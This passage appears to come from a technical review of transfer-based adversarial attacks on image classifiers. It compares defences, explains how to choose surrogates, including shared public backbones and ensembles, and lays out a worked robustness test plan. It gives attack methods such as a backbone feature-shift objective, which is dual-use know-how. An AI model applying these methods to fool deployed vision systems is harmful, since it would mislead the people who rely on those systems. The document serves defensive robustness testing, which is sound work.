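However, the proof has a gap, because it multiplies the average gradient over all images by a single perturbation. Strictly, the bound covers only one pattern added to every image, whereas the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. The bound also doesn't depend on the surrogate, so if it held for separate perturbations, it would protect against white-box attacks too.

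In the experiments, a larger trigger helped only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under transferred PGD rose from 15.4% with a trigger of 1 grey level to 75.3% with one of 16, then stayed between 72% and 75% for triggers of 32 and 64. Yu and colleagues suggest that the straight-line approximation fails for triggers this large. Their better version learns the trigger along with the network, so the trigger can be large in some places and small in others.

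The learned trigger did well in the 100-class test. The second column of figures is the mean accuracy over the ten attacks, and the last is the success rate corrected for clean error:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Corrected success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 39.1 | 52 |
| NRP | 77.4 | 58.2 | 25 |
| DiffPure | 75.6 | 66.0 | 13 |
| Adversarial training | 57.3 | 56.3 | 2 |
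| Trigger activation, learned | 77.1 | 66.4 | 14 |

Adversarial training stopped almost every attack, but trigger activation and DiffPure still classified more of the attacked images correctly because they were more accurate on clean images to begin with. The gap between trigger activation and DiffPure is too small to rank them. DiffPure's published average is 66.0%, but its ten individual results average 64.6%.

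Trigger activation was weakest against transformation attacks such as block shuffle and rotation, which reduced its accuracy to about 60%. Yu and colleagues did not test it by frequency band. Its protection depends partly on secrecy, since accuracy fell by about 8 points on four attacks when the attacker trained the surrogate the same way. Training took 8.3 hours, and classification was no slower than usual.

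### Detecting an attack from its traces

An owner can also try to reject perturbed images instead of classifying them correctly. The earlier experiment suggests that this is possible, because perturbations leave statistical traces whether or not a viewer notices them. Zhao and colleagues perturbed 500 photographs with each attack, then trained a ResNet-18 on 400 images per attack and tested it on the other 100. It identified the attack 60.4% of the time and the right family of attacks 75.6% of the time. It did worst on attacks that transform the image before each gradient, whose perturbations mix high and low frequencies.

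However, the experiment used only perturbed images, so it did not test whether the network could distinguish attacked photographs from clean ones. False alarms matter more in that task. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images will raise about ten false alarms for each attack it catches.

The victim model's output is a weaker clue to which attack was used. A classifier that used only the victim's five highest-ranked labels identified the attack 18.5% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance.

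Attacks that limit changes to frequency coefficients can leave an especially clear trace. The DCT coefficients of a natural image cluster around zero. When Liao and colleagues ran PGD with the same limit on every coefficient, many coefficients moved by the full limit in either direction, splitting the single peak at zero into two. A simple detector based on this distribution caught all the perturbed images. These were white-box attacks with visible periodic patterns, and an attacker could probably blur the two peaks by varying the size of the changes, so the result does not extend to frequency-domain attacks in general.

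### Choosing between the defences

The drops in clean accuracy in this table come from the 100-class test, except for PubDef's, which comes from Zhao and colleagues' photographs. The times are for ImageNet photographs.

| Defence | Perturbations it stops | Perturbations it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Small changes that do not cross a rounding boundary | Most transfer attacks at a limit of 16 | 28 points of clean accuracy; negligible time |
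| JPEG, quality 20 | Some fine, high-frequency patterns | Smooth patterns that survive rounding | 15 points; 0.05 seconds per batch |
| Random resizing and padding | Few; it slightly weakens patterns that depend on exact alignment | Smooth patterns and attacks that resize images themselves, such as DI | 2 points; negligible time |
| NRP | Patterns like those in its training, including CDA's in one study | Fine noise from PGD and DI; CDA in the 2026 benchmark | 3 points; 1.8 seconds per batch |
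| DiffPure | Fine noise from PGD, I-FGSM and DI | Many smooth patterns, including CDA and RFA; OPS | 5 points; 289 seconds per batch |
| Adversarial training, L∞ limit | Nearly all perturbations from ordinary surrogates at small limits | Smooth perturbations from similarly trained surrogates; some of OPS at a limit of 16 | 23 points; seven times the training time |
| PubDef | Designed for perturbations from public networks at a limit of 4 | Most strong attacks at a limit of 16 | 4.6% clean error on easy photographs; training needs perturbations from many networks |
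| Trigger activation | Most perturbations from ordinary surrogates at a limit of 8 | Some transformation attacks, and more when the surrogate has the same training | 4 points; 1.5 times the training time |

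## Choosing surrogates and attacks for a robustness test

Unlike the attackers they imitate, people who test their own classifier have the victim network, so they can count how often each perturbation fools it. They must still choose which surrogates and attacks to try, and the surrogate can matter as much as the attack. RFA differs from PGD mainly in its surrogate, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues, RFA with a lightly robust surrogate fooled Inception-v3 about twice as often as PGD did.

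### Similarity between surrogate and victim

An obvious strategy is to choose a surrogate that resembles the victim. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether a similarity score can predict transfer. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which works as follows:

1. Give both networks the same set of images.
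2. For one layer in each network, make a table of how alike the layer's outputs are for every pair of images.
3. Centre both tables by subtracting their averages, and compute the cosine between them. A score of 1 means that the two layers group the images in the same way.

The average similarity across layers ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 for the pairs of networks. Klause and Bunzel then tested 14 attacks between the networks and found no correlation between similarity and attack success that held across networks and attacks.

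They also trained a decision tree to predict success from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that query the surrogate instead of using its gradients, 96% of the predictions were within one percentage point. For gradient attacks and other white-box attacks as a group, only about 3% were that close, and the tree did worse than always predicting the average.

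Even the accurate predictions may depend little on similarity. Success rates for those attacks varied by only a few points, and the choice of surrogate made little difference. The number of layers largely identifies the victim, and a random split would put the same victims in both the training and test data. The tree could therefore have learned each victim's average success rate, which would not help with a new network.

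The success rates are also puzzling. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the surrogates, but several attacks that minimize the perturbation reached 92% to 94% on other networks. Transferred PGD succeeded 75% of the time when targeted and only 46% when untargeted, although targeted attacks are harder. These figures would make more sense if they were the share of images that the victim still classified correctly. Klause and Bunzel conclude that small networks such as AlexNet make the best surrogates and that large networks are the easiest victims, but both conclusions are backwards if the figures are in fact that share.

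Zhao and colleagues also found that a good surrogate does not have to resemble the victim. The ResNet-50 modified by IAA produced outputs further from those of the victim, DenseNet-121, than the ordinary ResNet-50 did (a distance of 22.4 against 14.8), and it classified only 34.9% of clean photographs correctly. Yet its perturbations fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.5% of images, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary version. Output distance and clean accuracy both describe how networks respond to clean images, whereas transfer depends on how they respond to small changes to those images.

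### Shared pretrained backbones

Sharing weights with the victim is a much more reliable advantage. Many developers start from a public backbone, a network already trained on a large image collection, then add a few layers and train on their own images. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers from 21 such backbones and tested about 20,000 pairs in which the surrogate and victim had the same backbone.

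Their simplest attack needs only the backbone and no labels. If $B(x)$ is the backbone's output for an image, the attack uses PGD to maximise

$$1-\cos\big(B(x+\delta),\,B(x)\big)$$

If the developer trained only the added layers, the victim still contains an exact copy of $B$, so the perturbation shifts its features as the attacker intended. The attacker doesn't know which label the added layers will assign to the shifted features, but a large enough shift will usually change the label. Separately trained networks lack this weakness because they represent features in different coordinates.

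This attack generally transferred better than attacks on surrogates fine-tuned with partial knowledge of the victim's training. In another experiment, it did about as well as attacks on surrogates with the same backbone and almost the same training as the victim. Once attackers have the victim's backbone, imitating the rest of its training seems to help little.

Victim models whose developers had trained only the added layers were almost as vulnerable as they were to a white-box attack. Training all the weights made attacks from fine-tuned surrogates much less effective. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only ten queries per image. They note that such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

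Testers whose classifier uses a public backbone should therefore include that backbone among the surrogates. Keeping the backbone's name secret offers limited protection if attackers can try the most popular backbones.

### Transformers as victims

Convolutional surrogates can make a transformer look safer than it is. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ limit of 8, DI made DenseNet-121 misclassify 91.6% of images but ViT only 20.7%. ViT misclassified 5.3% even without an attack. At a limit of 16, ViT was about as robust to the attacks as a network with a mid-ranking defence.

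The strongly robust version of RFA was an exception. At a perturbation limit of 16, it fooled ViT slightly more often than VGG-19 (73.3% of images versus 68.7%). A robustness test of a transformer should therefore include at least one transformer and one adversarially trained network as surrogates.

### Ensembles of surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can attack several surrogates at once. At each step, an ensemble attack computes a gradient on each of $K$ networks and follows their sum:

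$$g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nabla_x L(f_k(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_k(x),y)\|_2}$$

As in MI-FGSM, dividing by the norm gives every gradient equal weight. Otherwise the networks that the perturbation already fools would tend to contribute more than the ones it still needs to fool.

The cosine formula for transfer shows why ensembles help. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the victim's gradient and $\rho$ with every other surrogate's. The combined gradient then has a cosine with the victim's of

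$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

If $c$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, four surrogates raise the cosine from 0.10 to 0.175, so the perturbation needed falls from ten times the white-box size to about six times. Ten surrogates raise it to 0.23, and adding more can't raise it above 0.32. If the four surrogates are close copies of each other, with $\rho$ = 0.9, the cosine rises only to 0.104. An ensemble should therefore combine different designs and kinds of training. It must not include the victim, or the test no longer measures transfer. An ensemble of $K$ surrogates requires $K$ gradients per step.

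### Defended surrogates for defended victims

Most attack papers use only undefended surrogates. In a study for the AAMAS 2026 conference, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 networks, 89 of them defended. A longer version by Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) gives the L∞ limits as 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The figures are average error rates in per cent:

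| Images | Victims | Clean error | Attacks from undefended surrogates | Attacks from defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet | undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet | defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.3 |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and victim were both defended, even with different defences, or both undefended. Attacks made on defended surrogates raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 8.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for attacks made on undefended surrogates. The defended networks still resisted most of the attacks.

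An owner might therefore benefit from hiding whether a network is defended, because an attacker could then choose the wrong kind of surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the owner chooses whether to defend the network and the attacker chooses a surrogate. The benefit can be small, as the ImageNet averages in the table show. If the owner openly uses a defended network, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 32.3%. If the owner keeps the choice secret and uses an undefended network 8% of the time, the error rate is 32.2% whichever surrogate the attacker chooses.

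When Fenaux and colleagues analysed each attack separately, knowing the owner's choice gained the attacker an average of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Concealment helps more against an attacker who wrongly assumes that the network is undefended. In the table, that mistake lowers the error rate by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet, but an owner can't rely on the attacker making it.

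More importantly for a tester, using only undefended surrogates can understate how much accuracy a model loses under attack. When attackers could choose between defended and undefended surrogates, accuracy fell 3.73 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet as when they had to use undefended ones.

The strongly robust version of RFA had a larger effect. It raised the error rate of Zhao and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 62.0%, while the other attacks left it near the error rate on clean images. On a second adversarially trained network, which had added layers to suppress noise in its features, RFA produced an error rate of 53.4%, and no other attack exceeded 22.6%.

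Those attacks had a limit of 16, twice the limit used to train the two networks, and Zhao and colleagues did not test them at 8. The 62.0% therefore shows what can happen when an attack exceeds the limit a defence was built for. The smaller gains that Fenaux and colleagues measured are a better guide to attacks within that limit, although they are averages that include weak attacks.

A robust surrogate also can't replace an ordinary one. At a perturbation limit of 8, the strongly robust version of RFA fooled undefended DenseNet-121 on 22.7% of images, compared with 53.9% for PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50.

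### Choosing attacks by the question

The right attack depends on what the tester wants to find out:

| Question | Attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do simple transfer attacks work at all? | MI-FGSM, ten steps | It needs only ten gradients per image |
| How much damage could a strong attacker do? | OPS, with MEF or L2T as a check | They were among the strongest in the 2026 benchmark |
| How much damage is possible with less visible changes? | DI without momentum, at several small limits | It transferred well for its visibility |
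| Does a defence miss fine or smooth patterns? | DI from an ordinary surrogate and from an adversarially trained one | Adversarially trained surrogates produce smoother patterns |

L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, fooled VGG-16 on 95.1% of images and ViT on 63.2% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. A tester who wants to know how vulnerable a classifier is can simply run each attack at its best settings. To claim that one attack is better than another, the tester has to give both the same number of image copies and compare them at equal visibility.

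An attack's settings, such as the number of steps and the hidden layer it targets, can matter more than the choice of attack. Two studies tested the feature importance-aware attack (FIA) with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16. FIA fooled ViT on 12.6% of images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which used ten steps, and on 61.8% in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used 50 steps and the hidden layer that transferred best. Published rankings are therefore useful for shortlisting attacks, but testers should tune the number of steps themselves.

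If the owner purifies or compresses images before classification, the victim is the whole system, and every perturbed image should pass through all of it. The last row of the table matters most in this case because purifiers differ in which patterns they miss.

### A worked test plan

Suppose someone owns a classifier that identifies 120 plant species from photographs. Its developers started from a public ResNet-50 backbone and adversarially trained the classifier with an L∞ limit of 4.

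The tester collects 1,100 photographs, spread across the species, that the classifier labels correctly, and uses 100 to tune the attacks and 1,000 to produce the results. Because the classifier labels all the clean photographs correctly, the attack success rate needs no correction for errors the classifier would have made without the attack.

With $n$ images and a success rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is about

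$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images and 9.8 with 100. At a success rate of 5%, it is 1.4 points with 1,000 images and 4.3 with 100.

The tester uses four surrogates: the public backbone, an ordinary ResNet-50 with different pretraining, an ordinary ViT, and a Wide ResNet adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4. The other three must learn the 120 species, while the backbone does not. Training them on the owner's photographs favours the attacker, so the tester also trains one surrogate on photographs from another source to see how much this matters.

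The tester runs each attack from the beginning at perturbation limits of 4, 8 and 16. A limit of 4 matches the classifier's training, 8 is twice that, and 16 allows comparison with published work.

One control is random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by the full limit, which shows how many errors the size of the change causes by itself. The other is AutoAttack run directly on the classifier, which shows how vulnerable the classifier is when the attacker has full access.

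| Attack | Surrogate | Gradients per image | Success at 4 (%) | Success at 8 (%) | Success at 16 (%) | LPIPS at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 0 | | | | |
| AutoAttack | the classifier itself | | | | | |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 10 | | | | |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | | | | | |
| OPS | ResNet-50 and ViT together | | | | | |
| DI, 50 steps, 5 copies | ResNet-50 | 250 | | | | |
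| DI, 50 steps, 5 copies | adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 250 | | | | |
| Backbone attack, 50 steps | public backbone | 50 | | | | |

The tester should also save the result for each image, because this makes comparisons between attacks more precise. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 300 of the 1,000 images and another on 330. If the attacks used separate sets of images, a difference of 30 could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 21. If they used the same images, and only the first attack worked on 40 of them and only the second on 70, the standard error would be about 10, and the difference would probably be real.

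The saved results also show the share of images on which at least one attack succeeded. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of images, this combined rate can be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The combined rate applies to an attacker who can submit several versions of an image, while the success rate of the best single attack is a better guide for an attacker with one attempt.

### Reading two possible outcomes

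These invented results show two ways the test might turn out. The figures are success rates in per cent at limits of 4 and 8:

| Attack and surrogate | Robust surrogate works best: 4 | 8 | Backbone works best: 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AutoAttack on the classifier | 34 | 68 | 34 | 68 |
| OPS, ResNet-50 and ViT | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| DI, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 9 | 31 | 5 | 12 |
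| Backbone attack | 4 | 9 | 26 | 52 |

If the robust surrogate works best, the classifier shares a weakness with other adversarially trained networks. At a limit of 4, a test with only ordinary surrogates would have put the risk at 3% instead of 9%. The jump to 31% at a limit of 8 suggests that the protection weakens quickly beyond the training limit. The owner should look at the perturbed photographs to decide whether changes that large are a realistic threat. If they are, the next step is to retrain with a larger limit and measure how much clean accuracy falls.

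If the backbone attack works best, the classifier has probably kept too much of the public network. The tester can check this by running the same attack on a different public backbone. If the success rate falls close to that of random noise, the shared weights are the likely cause. The owner could then train more of the backbone's layers or start from a different network, and repeat the test. If the success rate stays near 26%, the classifier is vulnerable to feature attacks in general, and changing the backbone may not help.

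In both cases, AutoAttack's 34% result shows that the classifier is not robust to every small perturbation at the size limit used in training. The lower transfer rates will hold only if attackers don't find a better surrogate.

### From tested networks to unseen systems

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that no test can cover every surrogate and perturbation an attacker might use. They propose testing a classifier with more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, including at least one with high CKA similarity to the classifier and at least one with low similarity. A regression model would then estimate the risk from the results. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high similarity and 0.35 for low, but report no experiment testing the method.

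Using varied surrogates is sensible, but the thresholds are hard to apply. The 20 networks that Klause and Bunzel compared form 190 pairs, with an average similarity of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about four pairs lie above 0.55 and four below 0.35, so many classifiers would have no surrogate that is similar enough or none that is different enough. A tester could instead choose the most and least similar networks available. The regression step has weaker support because similarity did not reliably predict transfer.

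The number and variety of victim networks matter more than the number of images for predicting an attack's success on an unseen network. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 photographs, so the margin of error for DI's success rate on each network is less than 1.5 percentage points. But at a perturbation limit of 16, the standard deviation of that rate across their four undefended victims is about 30 points.

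Predicting whether a particular perturbed image will fool an unseen network is harder still. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to do reliably. A tester can count how many known networks an image fools, but even an image that fools all of them may fail on an unseen one. This uncertainty is a bigger obstacle for an attacker for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences than for one who can submit many images and needs only a few to succeed.

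Attacks can also transfer to commercial systems whose design and training data are unknown. Zhao and colleagues sent perturbed photographs to Google Cloud Vision, and the top label changed for 55% to 94% of them, depending on the attack. They tested only 100 images per attack, so many of the differences between attacks could be due to chance. The service also uses its own labels, and they counted any change in the top label as a success, so a change from "dog" to "terrier" would count. Random noise might cause some changes of that kind, and a noise control would show how many.

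Researchers have also developed black-box attacks on vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, but success is harder to define for these models. A model can omit an object, misname it, or describe it correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. A success rate from a classifier test can't be converted into a rate for any of these errors. The owner of such a system would have to decide which errors matter, then count them on clean, noisy and perturbed versions of the same images.
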